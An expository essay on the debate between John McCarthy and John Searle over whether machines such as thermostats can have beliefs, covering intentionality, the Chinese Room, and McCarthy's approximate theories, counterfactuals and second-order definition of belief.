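# Can machines have beliefs? The dispute between John McCarthy and John Searle

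## What does it mean to say that a machine believes something?

Around 1980, two Americans, the computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher John Searle, gave opposite answers to the question of whether machines can have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy wrote, "Machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". He added that most machines able to solve problems seem to have them too.

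Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quoted McCarthy's sentence to reject it. He held that the study of the mind starts from facts such as "humans have beliefs, while thermostats, telephones, and adding machines don't", and that any theory that denies such facts is false. He said he was asserting this without argument, but he then gave a few reasons. His main target in the article was the claim that a computer understands language merely because it runs the right program. He argued against it with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for symbols he cannot read.

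### The two men and the dates

McCarthy (1927–2011), who gave artificial intelligence its name, worked at Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In 1959 he proposed a program that would store knowledge as sentences and infer from them what to do. He approached belief as a designer, asking which ways of acquiring and using beliefs would lead to intelligent behaviour.

Searle (1932–2025) taught philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley. He took his degrees at Oxford, where he was a Rhodes scholar, according to the author's note to his 1990 article in *Scientific American*. His early work dealt with speech acts, which are acts performed by speaking, such as asserting, ordering and promising. His book *Intentionality* (1983) extended the analysis to mental states. Its basic assumption is that the philosophy of language is a branch of the philosophy of mind, which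 a philosopher reviewing the book in the *Review of Metaphysics* in 1984 called well-founded. On that assumption, words get their meaning from minds, and handling words well does not give a machine a mind.

The thermostat sentence appears in a partial draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, in a file dated 29 April 1976. McCarthy issued the finished paper as a Stanford laboratory memo in March 1979, and it was published the same year in a collection edited by Martin Ringle. Searle's article followed in 1980 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which printed it with 27 commentaries and his replies. McCarthy wrote one of the commentaries. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, a draft from April 1980, he complained that Searle's dismissal of thermostat beliefs rested on a misunderstanding.

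Searle repeated the Chinese Room argument in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*. In January 1990, *Scientific American* brought the dispute to a general audience with an article by Searle and a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, McCarthy (1990) first wondered whether a computer scientist should stay out of a debate among philosophers, then said that Searle had inadvertently made a claim that someone could test by experiment.

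### What a belief is

A belief is a state of taking something to be true. The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be true, such as *that it is raining*. To ascribe a belief is to say that a person, an animal or a machine has it.

Searle divides a state of this kind into its psychological mode and its content. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of university course notes on his theory, gives his notation as S(p), where S is the mode and p the content. The belief that it is raining is written Bel(it is raining), and the desire that it should rain is written Des(it is raining). The two states have the same content and differ only in mode.

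Searle uses two further terms to describe how such states relate to the world. The *conditions of satisfaction* of a state are what must be the case for it to succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, a desire if it is fulfilled, and an intention if the person who has it carries it out. The belief that it is raining and the desire for rain have the same condition, rain, but they differ in *direction of fit*. If the sky is clear, a person who believes that it is raining is mistaken and ought to change her mind, because a belief is supposed to match the world. Searle calls this a mind-to-world direction of fit. A farmer who wants rain under the same sky has made no mistake. His desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit, because the weather would have to change to match it. Georgalis notes that Searle borrowed the idea from the theory of speech acts, in which a statement is false if it does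 not match the facts, but an order is not defective just because nobody obeys it.

This notion of belief is demanding because it requires that a belief can be right or wrong. A state that merely varies with the weather, as a puddle does, does not qualify. Searle invoked these features when he asked what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs, and he concluded that it was not even a candidate. McCarthy was happy to speak of a thermostat that *mistakenly* believes a room is too cold. Both men accept that a believer can be wrong, but they disagree about whether the thermostat's error belongs to the thermostat or only to the people who rely on it.

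### Intentionality, understanding and consciousness

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Despite its name, it has no special connection with intending to do things. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that every mental phenomenon contains an object, so that in love something is loved and in hate something is hated. Searle's definition is narrower and covers only some mental states, including beliefs, desires and intentions but not undirected forms of anxiety and depression. An intention, such as the intention to take an umbrella, is therefore just one kind of intentional state. McCarthy used "intention" in the ordinary sense. He was tempted to say that a machine intends an action when it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He instead proposed to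 treat that as one axiom for intention, with others still to come.

Sentences, maps and road signs are also about things, but only because people use them that way. Searle calls this derived intentionality. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts and Intentionality* describes his view that the meaning of words rests on something biologically more basic, the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain, which a system has regardless of how anyone else uses or interprets it. When Searle denies that machines have beliefs, he means that they lack intrinsic intentionality. He does not dispute that a printout can be about the weather in the way a newspaper can.

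Both men said that understanding requires more than belief. For Searle, to understand something, one must have the relevant mental states, and those states must be true or successful, though he set the second requirement aside in his article. McCarthy found the concept difficult, but thought it should involve knowing a collection of facts, including general laws from which one can deduce the answers to questions. He concluded that a thermostat may believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", a point his critics tend to overlook. The parts of the sentence "the room is too cold" belong to the language of the person describing the thermostat, and nothing inside the device needs to correspond to each part. So on McCarthy's terms, proving that a machine understands nothing would not show that it believes nothing.

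A person is not conscious of most of her beliefs at any given moment. She still believes that Paris is in France while she is asleep. Searle accepted this, and counted only some intentional states as conscious. But he wrote in 1979 that he believed only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional states, and admitted that he did not know how to demonstrate it.

McCarthy instead explained awareness as belief in certain sentences, and self-awareness as belief in sentences about oneself. He expected self-awareness to come in many kinds, and sketched four levels. At the lowest, a being can constantly observe or control certain quantities, such as the positions of its joints. At the highest, it can apply words like "believes" and "wants" to itself. On this view, consciousness is built out of beliefs, so there is nothing odd about a machine that has a few beliefs but no consciousness.

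The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that Searle's later conclusions about consciousness do not follow directly from his 1980 argument, which concerned understanding. Someone who rejects the link between the two might hold that a program could produce understanding without consciousness. Conversely, an elaborate robot might have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any human language. McCarthy's policy was likewise to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, because the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds", and he refused in advance to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities".

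### What the calculator prints

Searle's argument also depends on the distinction between *syntax* and *semantics*. Syntax concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining and changing them. Semantics concerns what the symbols mean or refer to.

When someone enters "2 + 2 =" on a pocket calculator, the display shows "4". The circuits respond to one electrical pattern by producing another, and one can describe the whole process without mentioning numbers. If the keys and display showed squares and triangles instead of digits, the circuits would go through the same steps. Those steps are the syntax, and the semantics is the fact that the mark "4" stands for the number four, which is why the answer is correct and why anyone wanted it.

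Searle used nearly the same example, with a computer that types "4" when someone types in the sum. The computer, he wrote, has no idea that "4" means 4 or that it means anything at all. In his view, a programmer could not fix this by adding a dictionary, because that would only supply more symbols. Any meaning the symbols have is in the minds of the people who write the program and read the output. Searle also argued that a belief, such as the belief that it is raining, is defined by its content. It has no particular shape, since the same belief can be expressed in English, French or any number of other languages.

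McCarthy could accept much of Searle's point about symbols. He chose the language for stating a machine's beliefs to suit the person describing the machine, and he did not assume that the machine contains sentences in that language. Since a thermostat contains no sentences, Searle's point applies most strongly to programs that process language, and he needs a separate argument about the thermostat.

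### Four positions

*Behaviourism* defines a mental quality by what a system does or is disposed to do. On a simple version, a person believes that it is raining if she tends to do things like take an umbrella and answer "yes" when asked if it is. McCarthy thought such definitions awkward because one mental state can keep another from showing. For example, someone might think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

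*Functionalism* defines a mental state by its causal role, which consists of what causes the state, how it interacts with other states and what it leads to. The material that fills the role does not matter, just as a doorstop can be made of wood or iron. A functionalist can therefore attribute beliefs to beings with nothing like a human brain. Functionalists can also consider what happens inside a system, whereas strict behaviourists consider only its behaviour.

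Searle uses the name *Strong AI* for the claims that a suitably programmed computer literally has mental states and that its program thereby explains human cognition. This view is close to the form of functionalism that defines mental states by their computational roles.

Searle had no objection to *weak AI*, which is only the claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because they let researchers state psychological hypotheses precisely enough to test.

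McCarthy does not fit neatly into this scheme, although Searle quoted him as though he did. He ascribed beliefs to machines, but in his 1980 commentary he explicitly rejected the second half of strong AI. He wrote that a program that understands is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is, and that at best it illustrates a theory. He added that he could not decide whether this complaint applied to Searle or only to some of the researchers Searle was criticising.

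### Useful, true, and what makes it true

In much of their argument, the two camps fail to separate three questions about a sentence such as "the machine believes that the room is too cold": whether it is useful to say, whether it is true, and, if it is true, what makes it so.

McCarthy considered it useful to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so helps people understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair it. Usefulness depends on who is speaking, and in his commentary McCarthy tied it to what someone knows about a system and how that person can best express it. A technician who can see every wire may have no use for talk of belief, while the owner of the house may find it the quickest way to describe the fault. Whether the machine has the belief does not seem to depend on the speaker.

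Whether it is useful to say that a machine has beliefs is a separate question from whether it is true. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and nobody is confused. Searle regarded such remarks as natural but metaphorical, because tools extend human purposes and so people extend the vocabulary of purposes to tools. On that view the remarks would be useful but not true. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs beliefs in order to study thermostats, but he maintained that ascribing beliefs to them is legitimate, meaning that the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He did not quite say whether that makes the ascription true. His abstract calls such ascriptions "sometimes correct", which sounds like truth, whereas "can be said to have beliefs" is more guarded. Searle ignored this caution and took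 the claim to be that the piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in exactly the sense in which our spouses and children have them, and this reading is part of what McCarthy complained was a misunderstanding.

Someone can have good evidence that a machine has beliefs and still be wrong. Searle agreed that if a robot behaved like a human over a wide range of situations, and we knew nothing more about it, it would be rational, even irresistible, to ascribe intentionality to it. But he thought we should withdraw the ascription if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did.

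McCarthy and Searle disagree most deeply about what makes it true that something has a belief, even when they agree that it has one. Both would accept that a woman looking out at a wet street believes that it is raining. For Searle, this is true because of what her brain causes. He holds that the difference between mental and non-mental systems must lie in the systems themselves, since otherwise anyone could count people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. A functionalist would point to the causal role of her state. McCarthy would assign beliefs across all of a system's states and judge the whole assignment by how well it fits what the system does and how it changes. On his account, a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense she does, though very few, whereas on Searle's it has none because it doesn't cause what her brain causes.

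## Why did McCarthy ascribe beliefs to machines?

McCarthy wanted to build machines that behave intelligently. He expected people to need the language of belief to describe these machines, and the machines to need it to deal with people and each other. He opened *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* with two standards. Ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

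McCarthy thought it most straightforward to ascribe mental qualities to machines of known structure, such as thermostats and operating systems, and most useful to ascribe them to things whose structure people hardly know. Anyone can check what a thermostat's supposed belief amounts to, because the mechanism is visible, but ascribing the belief is less useful for the same reason.

McCarthy argued that to say reasonably briefly what we know about a machine's state, we may have to ascribe mental qualities to it, "or qualities isomorphic to them" (qualities with the same structure, whatever they are called). He allowed that logic perhaps never requires ascribing mental qualities, even to a human being.

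McCarthy started with a physical system and asked when to ascribe beliefs to it. He described this as the converse of reductionism, in which one starts with beliefs and asks how to reduce them to physics. He answered that we ascribe beliefs for the same reason we ascribe any other quality, which is to convey information. Saying "The program believes its user has gone home" is informative only if the program could have been in a different state, or if another program might be.

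### Six reasons, with the listing in hand

To sharpen the question, McCarthy imagined a program whose complete instructions we have. Its structure determines what it will do in any environment, and we can find out what that is by simulating the program and the environment together, without using the concept of belief. He nevertheless gave six reasons for using the concept, which a program that books airline seats can illustrate.

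The program's listing does not show what state the program is in. The listing stays the same as the program stores new information about its passengers, and usually nobody can observe the state directly. The facts an outsider can learn about it may be easiest to express as beliefs or goals. Simulation may not help either, because it could be "a billion times too slow", or because nobody has the facts about the environment in a form that a simulation can use. But a clerk who knows that the program believes a flight is full can predict, without a computer, that it will turn the next passenger away.

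Ascribing beliefs may also support general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish, for example that the program never sells a seat it believes is taken. Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the program's code. They are also likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. A programmer can first diagnose the fault as a false belief, then read only the code needed to find how the program represents that belief and what caused it. The best way to describe the difference between two programs may be to say that they believe different things.

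McCarthy called all these reasons epistemological, because people ascribe beliefs to cope with limits on their ability to gather facts, predict from them and generalise. He did not claim that the listing leaves anything out. In a note he distinguished two kinds of adequate description. A *metaphysically adequate* description can express the complete facts, whether or not anybody could discover them. The French mathematician Laplace thought that the positions and velocities of all the particles in the universe would provide one. An *epistemologically adequate* description can express what someone is actually in a position to find out. A robot that could describe liquids only by the positions and velocities of their molecules could not record what it learned from its camera about a cup of hot coffee. McCarthy suggested that one might summarise his paper as the claim that an epistemologically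 adequate description of facts about machines, especially future intelligent ones, needs mental concepts.

Engineers describe a computer at several levels. Transistors make up logic circuits, the circuits carry out basic instructions, and people write programs in languages that hide those instructions. Someone working at a higher level can ignore the lower ones completely, because the higher-level facts determine what happens next. McCarthy admitted that when we describe people by their mental states, or societies by their goals, the description is always highly incomplete and we cannot fully predict behaviour from it. This makes the level of belief less secure than the level of logic circuits.

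### The computer that will not run a program

A time-sharing system lets many people use one computer as if each had their own. In the 1970s such systems often stayed in use for many years while programmers kept making small changes, and the people who corrected errors had often not written the original code.

Suppose a user complains that the system will not run his program. McCarthy wrote that the system may believe that the user does not want to run it, persistently believe that he has just had his turn, or believe that he has used up his quota of computer time or that his program needs an unavailable resource. If the complaint is justified, the belief is false. The user can check the different possibilities by asking again, looking at his account or submitting a smaller job. According to McCarthy, people can often test such hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding of how the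 system works inside.

McCarthy retold the example in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), drafted for *Psychology Today*, and this time included the possibility that the system has a bug. Unlike the other explanations, that one does not mention a mental state. The system's programmer might be able to translate the others into statements about the computer's memory, but a user usually could not, even if he programmed systems for a living.

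For McCarthy, the advantage of saying that the system believes the user is over his quota is that this leaves open how the system works. It could keep a table of quotas, calculate each balance afresh or get the answer from another machine. The diagnosis would still make sense if someone completely rewrote the accounting software. In this example, though, "the system has him down as over his quota" would probably work as well without mentioning belief.

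McCarthy thought ordinary remarks about animals work in the same way. In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), another draft, he considered the sentence "The dog wants to go out". He thought it was useful because it connects with the dog's behavior, with predictions about what it will do, and with facts about its nervous system, without being shorthand for any one of them. There are many ways to tell that a dog wants to go out, and most speakers know nothing about its nervous system. The sentence is also useful because it corresponds in an informative way to similar statements about people.

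### Robots that know all the physics

People don't fully know the design of the machines around them or the physics of their world. McCarthy's most ambitious example uses a world whose physics is fully known, to see whether ascribing beliefs would still be necessary. That world is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, which takes place on an endless grid of cells, each in state 0 or state 1. At every step, a cell in state 0 changes to 1 if exactly three of its eight neighbours are in state 1. A cell in state 1 stays that way if two or three of its neighbours are in state 1, and otherwise changes to 0. Conway and R. W. Gosper had shown that patterns of cells can form computers that run any program and make copies of themselves.

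McCarthy imagined several of these computers, which he called Life robots, on one grid, programmed to study their world, communicate, cooperate and compete. They can know the laws of their world exactly, because Conway's rule is its entire physics. Each robot can also carry a record of how the world began, so in principle it can simulate any amount of the world's history.

But the simulation always runs behind events, so it can't catch up with the present, let alone predict the future. No mathematical method can remove this limit in general. If a method could forecast every Life pattern faster than the pattern unfolds, one could build a robot that uses it to forecast its own next action and then does something else, making the forecast wrong. McCarthy compared this to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Some patterns can still be forecast, such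 as those that never change.

McCarthy claimed that to succeed among other robots, a robot will need programs that ascribe beliefs and purposes to them and predict their reactions by assuming they will do what they believe will achieve their goals. Its designer might build this psychology in, or the robot might learn it from experience or by taking other robots apart, in a kind of experimental biology. It might also work the psychology out from the physics and the starting position together, but not from the physics alone, because the same physical rule allows infinitely many kinds of robot.

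McCarthy admitted that he made the central claim without "any idea of how to give a mathematical proof". He did show that the robots need shortcuts, but a shortcut need not involve beliefs. A robot might instead use statistics about how its rivals usually move. Ascribing beliefs should help in situations nobody has seen before. A robot that knows what a rival wants and where it thinks the prize is can guess where the rival will go, even if it has never gone there. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that every successful robot must reason this way. McCarthy nevertheless concluded that any successful problem solver would need much of human mental structure, and that this structure is therefore not an accident of evolution or a product of our particular physics.

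### One quality at a time

McCarthy had a practical reason for considering mental qualities one at a time instead of asking whether a machine has a mind. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he argued that if people included most of the qualities of the human mind in their definition of a mind, they would conclude that present machines have no minds. They would then stop there and lose the help of the everyday psychology they already use on each other. He called his policy "conservative piecemeal ascription" in *Ascribing mental qualities*, his notes for a 1987 philosophy colloquium.

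McCarthy used the word "conservative" to mean that he would ascribe some qualities freely to simple machines, as he ascribed beliefs to thermostats, but would apply strict criteria for each quality. He withheld many qualities. In his view, most machines that people had found worth building had no beliefs about beliefs, though he expected programs to need such beliefs to work out what they did not know and where to find it. He thought programmers could probably produce something like love or hate, though intelligent behaviour did not require it, but humour and the appreciation of beauty seemed much harder to produce.

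McCarthy also did not think that complexity alone was a reason to ascribe beliefs to a machine. He noted that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. He thought the same might be true of a computer's basic hardware, considered apart from its program. He did not explain what cars lack, but presumably the driver of a 1979 car would not have understood any of its states better by treating them as beliefs.

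McCarthy's remarks on chess show why it matters to say which beliefs a machine lacks, as well as which it has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had used chess programs to argue for a similar view of machines, but McCarthy thought Dennett gave the programs too much credit. In McCarthy's view, they had beliefs about particular positions but almost no general beliefs about chess, and he blamed many of their weaknesses on this. A critic who denies all beliefs to chess programs cannot use a missing belief to explain why a particular program plays badly. McCarthy also distinguished using a law of logic from believing it. Many programs could infer one sentence from others but could not reason about their own ability to do so.

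### Programs that reason from sentences

The policy suited the program McCarthy had proposed in 1959, which would reason from stored sentences in a formal language and do whatever it concluded would advance its goals. A camera might supply a picture as a large array of numbers, which other parts of the program might turn into a list of regions and then a list of objects. The sentences would still control the program, since some of them would state what the arrays and lists represent. The program could get new sentences by inference, by calculating from what it observed, or from what people and machines told it.

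McCarthy divided the work into an epistemological problem and a heuristic one. The epistemological problem is to decide what information about the world the program needs and how to express it, so that solutions follow logically from the data. The heuristic problem is to find those solutions. He considered the epistemological problem more basic. The information the program needs includes the fact that some objects have beliefs and purposes of their own.

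A program that plans a trip to Boston, for example, has to know which travel agents and reservation computers know about flights. It also has to represent the information in a timetable, perhaps as a passive sort of knowledge. It cannot inspect the inner workings of every agent and computer it deals with. The better it is at interpreting what they tell it, the less it needs to know about how they store their information, and the more its ascriptions of belief will resemble the ones people make about each other. So the theory of belief that an engineer uses to describe the program would also work for the program when it describes people and other machines.

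McCarthy was also interested in very simple machines because he hoped to work out theories of belief in that simpler setting and then apply them to people. The sentence-storing program would provide a check on any general criterion for belief, the subject of his formal definition. A good criterion should count the sentences the designer put in as the program's beliefs. He wrote that he would be somewhat embarrassed if an entirely different set of beliefs met the criterion as well or better.

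### Does usefulness show that the belief exists?

The usefulness of ascribing beliefs to a machine shows something about the machine. The person repairing the time-sharing system may suspect that it has a false belief about the user's quota, then discover that the trouble lies elsewhere. Her competing hypotheses must describe states of the system that really differ, or testing them would not help her fix it.

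The difference need not be a difference in belief. For centuries navigators found their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere turning around the Earth. The method works because it captures real regularities, but there is no such sphere. McCarthy's six reasons are especially weak evidence that machines have beliefs because they depend mainly on what the person describing the machine doesn't know. Only the argument from general statements might still hold for someone with unlimited computing speed, who could run any number of simulations and still want a rule that covers them all.

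Another difficulty is that, if usefulness makes the ascription true, the same time-sharing system would have beliefs for its user, who needs to mention them, but none for its author, who can look at the memory. Dennett, whom *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes, considered it "intolerable" that something should be a believer for one observer but not for another, cleverer one. One could instead compare how simple the descriptions are, regardless of who is looking, as *Agents and Devices* (2018) does. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that is mechanically a large list of apparently arbitrary numbers, yet "it wants to win at Go" is very simple to state. This test depends less on any one person's ignorance, but it still compares descriptions, and the simpler one could be a convenient fiction.

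McCarthy's engineering could succeed even if the machines had no beliefs. The trip planner gets its ticket if it treats the reservation computer as knowing about flights, whether or not the computer knows anything. The August 1983 draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* comes close to saying this when it discusses a cash machine, which its designers made "act as if" it had the thought that an account was empty. A customer who wants cash should treat the machine as if it knows such things. Mathematicians can study this as-if relation in its own right. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that it is valuable to have a theory of how even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent. One can develop such a theory without deciding whether the thermostat really is an agent.

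McCarthy sometimes went further than "as if". In *Ascriptionism* (1983), an unfinished draft, he proposed that things have mental properties "only in the sense that they can usefully be ascribed them". This account of what belief is applies to people as well as machines. He defended it with the example of a child who says that Fido thinks the bone is in her left hand. The child has no definition of belief, but she ascribes a belief to Fido for the same reason that a physicist ascribes momentum or entropy, because a quantity that can't be observed directly helps to explain what people observe. McCarthy concluded that philosophers should study the central cases of belief and how it relates to wants and intentions, instead of looking for an exact boundary.

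The example supports McCarthy's advice about method better than it supports the doctrine. The child has no definition of a dog either, but Fido exists whether or not she finds it useful to talk about him. The comparison with physics raises a similar problem, since most physicists would say a planet had momentum before anyone found it useful to say so.

McCarthy's standard of legitimacy does not depend on this doctrine, but it does depend on what we mean when we say that a person believes something. Suppose a bank clerk believes that an account is empty. If this means only that she is in a state that came about in certain ways, will lead her to refuse a withdrawal, and would be changed by a deposit slip, then we can say the same of the cash machine. Searle thought it also means that her state has intrinsic intentionality. If Searle was right, calling the machine a believer does not express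 the same information about it as about the clerk, so the ascription fails McCarthy's test, however much it helps the customer.

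## How can one tell which beliefs a machine has?

Someone who accepts that a machine can have beliefs still has to work out which ones it has. McCarthy thought this problem had seemed harder than it was because philosophers explicitly used only weak methods of definition. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he proposed two other methods. *Definition relative to an approximate theory* gives a concept a meaning only within a simplified account of the world. *Second-order structural definition* sets standards for judging a complete assignment of beliefs to a machine, instead of defining each belief separately.

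### Meaning inside a theory

Scientists usually define a concept as part of a theory rather than in an isolated sentence, and they accept the theory if it fits a large collection of phenomena. McCarthy wanted to treat intention and other common-sense concepts in the same way, except that a common-sense concept means something only within its theory, and nobody can define it more precisely than the theory permits.

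He sketched how such a theory relates to a more detailed one. Let T be a detailed theory, in which s stands for the state of the world, and let T′ be an approximate theory with its own states, s′. The predicate atp(s, T′) is true if T′ is applicable when the world is in state s. The relation corr(s, s′) holds if s′ is an approximate state corresponding to s. Two conditions link the theories:

- ∀s (atp(s, T′) ⊃ ∃s′ corr(s, s′)): wherever the approximate theory applies, some approximate state corresponds to the detailed one.
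- ∀s ∀s′ (corr(s, s′) ⊃ f1(s) = f1′(s′)): certain quantities have the same value in both theories.

T′ may also contain quantities, such as g1′(s′), that correspond to nothing in T. Someone might manage to construct a matching quantity in T, but it would often look arbitrary, because people have only ever used the concept inside T′. McCarthy thought this was why a useful concept can seem to vanish when we examine it too closely.

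McCarthy later illustrated the relation with toy blocks in *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*. In a simple theory, one block is either on another or not. In a more detailed theory, the upper block can be off-centre by various distances, so many detailed states correspond to one simple state. A robot can plan with the simple theory and carry out the plan in the detailed world. The plan works if moving the block and then simplifying the description gives the same result as simplifying first and then moving the block. If a real block is half on and half off another, the simple theory may give no answer. McCarthy's *Notes on Approximate Theories* (1980) allows for a theory that sometimes fails to determine what happens next, or that implies it will stop applying after a while.

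A concept with blurred edges can still appear in sentences that are definitely true. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, and McCarthy doubted that there was even an unknown truth about each rock, but climbers definitely reached the summit in 1953. Another of his examples was the sentence "The United States wants Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait", which was true in 1990. People correctly inferred from it that the United States would act to get its way.

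McCarthy distinguished two ways of refining an approximate concept. A child who can barely tell lemons from other yellow fruit can refine the concept by learning more about lemons, which are a definite species. With taxable income, learning more eventually stops helping, and the courts have to define the concept further. McCarthy did not discuss whether belief is more like lemons or taxable income. If it is like lemons, investigators might discover that thermostats have no beliefs, but if it is like taxable income, people will partly have to decide whether thermostats have them.

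### If x were 2

The concepts that McCarthy knew how to define in this way all involve counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, he wanted to call a machine's output a *deliberate action* if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To apply this definition, one has to imagine the machine with different intentions and everything else the same.

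McCarthy showed what this requires with a small theory, A, in which one quantity depends on three others: u = f(x, y, z). He stipulated that f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. When x, y and z are all 1, u is 3. It is then true within A that if x were 2, u would be 5, because supposing that x is 2 means changing only x and leaving y and z at 1. A set of states whose components can vary separately like this is called a Cartesian product.

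In the world outside the theory, changing x might also change y. Someone could argue that if x were 2, y would be 3. McCarthy did not say what f was, but 2x + yz fits both of his values, and with that formula u would be 7 instead of 5. So two people can accept the same formula as a law of nature and still disagree about the counterfactual, because no single state of the whole world corresponds to changing x alone.

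Even a theory with suitable components leaves some counterfactuals without a clear meaning. McCarthy's draft *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* (1986) considers a point with coordinates (1, 2, 3). If its first coordinate were 7, its distance from the origin would be √62, or about 7.9. But it is unclear how far from the origin the point would be if it were 5 units from (2, 2, 2), since many points fit that description.

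People reason this way without mathematics. A ski instructor sees a beginner fall and says that the beginner would have stayed up if he had bent his knees in the turn. A colleague thinks he fell because he did not put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. McCarthy thought they could agree because they shared a theory of skiing. In the 1986 draft, where the colleague is right instead, he explained what the theory might contain. It represents the skier as a collection of masses with joints, whose progress depends on the slope and on how he moves his joints. Some movements lead to a fall, some do not, and for others the theory does not determine the outcome. Because the theory does not predict which movements the skier will make, the instructors can substitute a slightly different movement for the one they saw and work out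 the result.

McCarthy contrasted this with the accounts of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. They held that a counterfactual is true if its consequent is true in the closest possible world to ours in which the supposition holds. McCarthy's main complaint was that their accounts offer no way of finding the closest world, so a programmer cannot use them to make a computer reason like the ski instructors.

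McCarthy applied his method to free will. A machine's action is free, relative to a theory that ascribes beliefs to it, if changing its belief from "I should do X now" to "I shouldn't do X now" would have stopped it from doing X. Two people could agree on the result of this test but disagree about whether to accept the theory. McCarthy called questions within the theory *internal* and questions about whether to accept it *external*, and he expected internal questions to be technical and have definite answers. Searle's refusal to grant a thermostat any beliefs concerns the external question.

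The method depends on finding the right components to vary. *Useful Counterfactuals* (Costello and McCarthy 1999) developed the idea of changing one component at a time. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist with his own theory of causation, reviewed the paper and objected that everyone already assumes something must stay constant, and he wanted to know what. His own answer was to change a single mechanism and keep the others. To ask what would have happened if one member of a firing squad had not fired, Pearl alters the mechanism that made that man obey the captain. The captain has still given the order, so the prisoner still dies. Costello and McCarthy replied that the skiing example was more useful in practice than the firing squad, but they agreed that their theorem did not explain where the components come from. This gap matters when the components are beliefs. A man who stopped believing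 that it was raining would probably also stop believing that he needed his umbrella, and McCarthy gave no general rule for deciding which of the man's beliefs to hold fixed.

### Judging a whole set of beliefs

McCarthy preferred *structural* definitions, which refer to the state a system is in, to behavioural ones. He imagined a determined behaviourist trying to understand an electronic computer by defining each of its qualities through behaviour. The behaviourist would get nowhere, because to make testable predictions he would have to postulate a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure and an input-output system all at once. McCarthy also argued from his experience as a designer that programmers build certain mental qualities into a program to get the behaviour they want. They could often have got that behaviour in other ways, and the program does not always behave as they wanted.

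If we know a machine's structure, we can write a *belief predicate*, B(s, p), which is true if the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. In the approximate-theory method, s was a state of the world, not of the machine. B is like a table with a row for each state, a column for each sentence, and a tick wherever the machine in that state believes that sentence. McCarthy called this definition *first-order*, and also ad hoc because it is made for one machine.

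A general first-order definition would be a single predicate, B(W, M, s, p), that covered any machine M in any world W. McCarthy did not see how to give one and thought it was impossible, though he did not prove this. For example, one thermostat may register that a room is too cold by the bend of a metal strip, and another by a number in a memory chip. Someone defining the belief directly from the machine's state would have to find what these two states share with each other and with the state of a shivering person, but not with other bent strips and stored numbers.

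McCarthy defined a *second-order* predicate, β(W, M, B), which is true if B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. It is second-order because B is itself a predicate. By "good", McCarthy meant that B ascribes to M the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true. He noted that Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism, had in effect proposed second-order definitions of psychological properties in 1970.

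McCarthy conjectured that many informal arguments against reducing mental concepts to physics would turn out to be sketches of arguments that these concepts need second-order definitions. He read Donald Davidson's arguments this way. Davidson had claimed that even someone who knew every detail of an artificial man's construction could not define his mental qualities physically. McCarthy took this to rule out first-order definitions but not second-order ones. He hoped logicians would prove that some second-order definitions cannot be reduced to first-order ones, but he had not proved this himself.

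β judges a whole assignment of beliefs, so McCarthy needed a further rule for single beliefs. A machine believes p in state s if all reasonably good belief predicates agree that it does. If one good predicate ascribes a belief and another leaves it out, the machine does not count as having it. The rule needs a proviso, because McCarthy admitted that there may be no B that satisfies β. In that case, it would be trivially true that all the good predicates agree on any sentence whatever, and the machine would believe everything.

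### The seven criteria

McCarthy then gave what he called an approximate second-order definition of belief. One chooses a convenient language for stating the machine's beliefs, then judges a proposed B by seven criteria:

1. The beliefs that B ascribes in any state should include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of them.
2. The beliefs should change in a reasonable way, and not too fast. New ones should follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or come in as observations or as messages from outside.
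3. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible. McCarthy expected that people and machines would sometimes have contradictory beliefs, but thought we should be able to keep areas of consistency.
4. The machine should act rationally, doing what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy treated goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...".
5. If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we are ascribing to it a goal that involves lying.
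6. Sometimes B should include introspective beliefs, such as a machine's belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
7. B should be economical. The fewer beliefs it ascribes and the less they change, the better, as long as they account for the machine's behaviour and changes of state. A predicate that fits a whole family of machines is better than one that fits a single machine.

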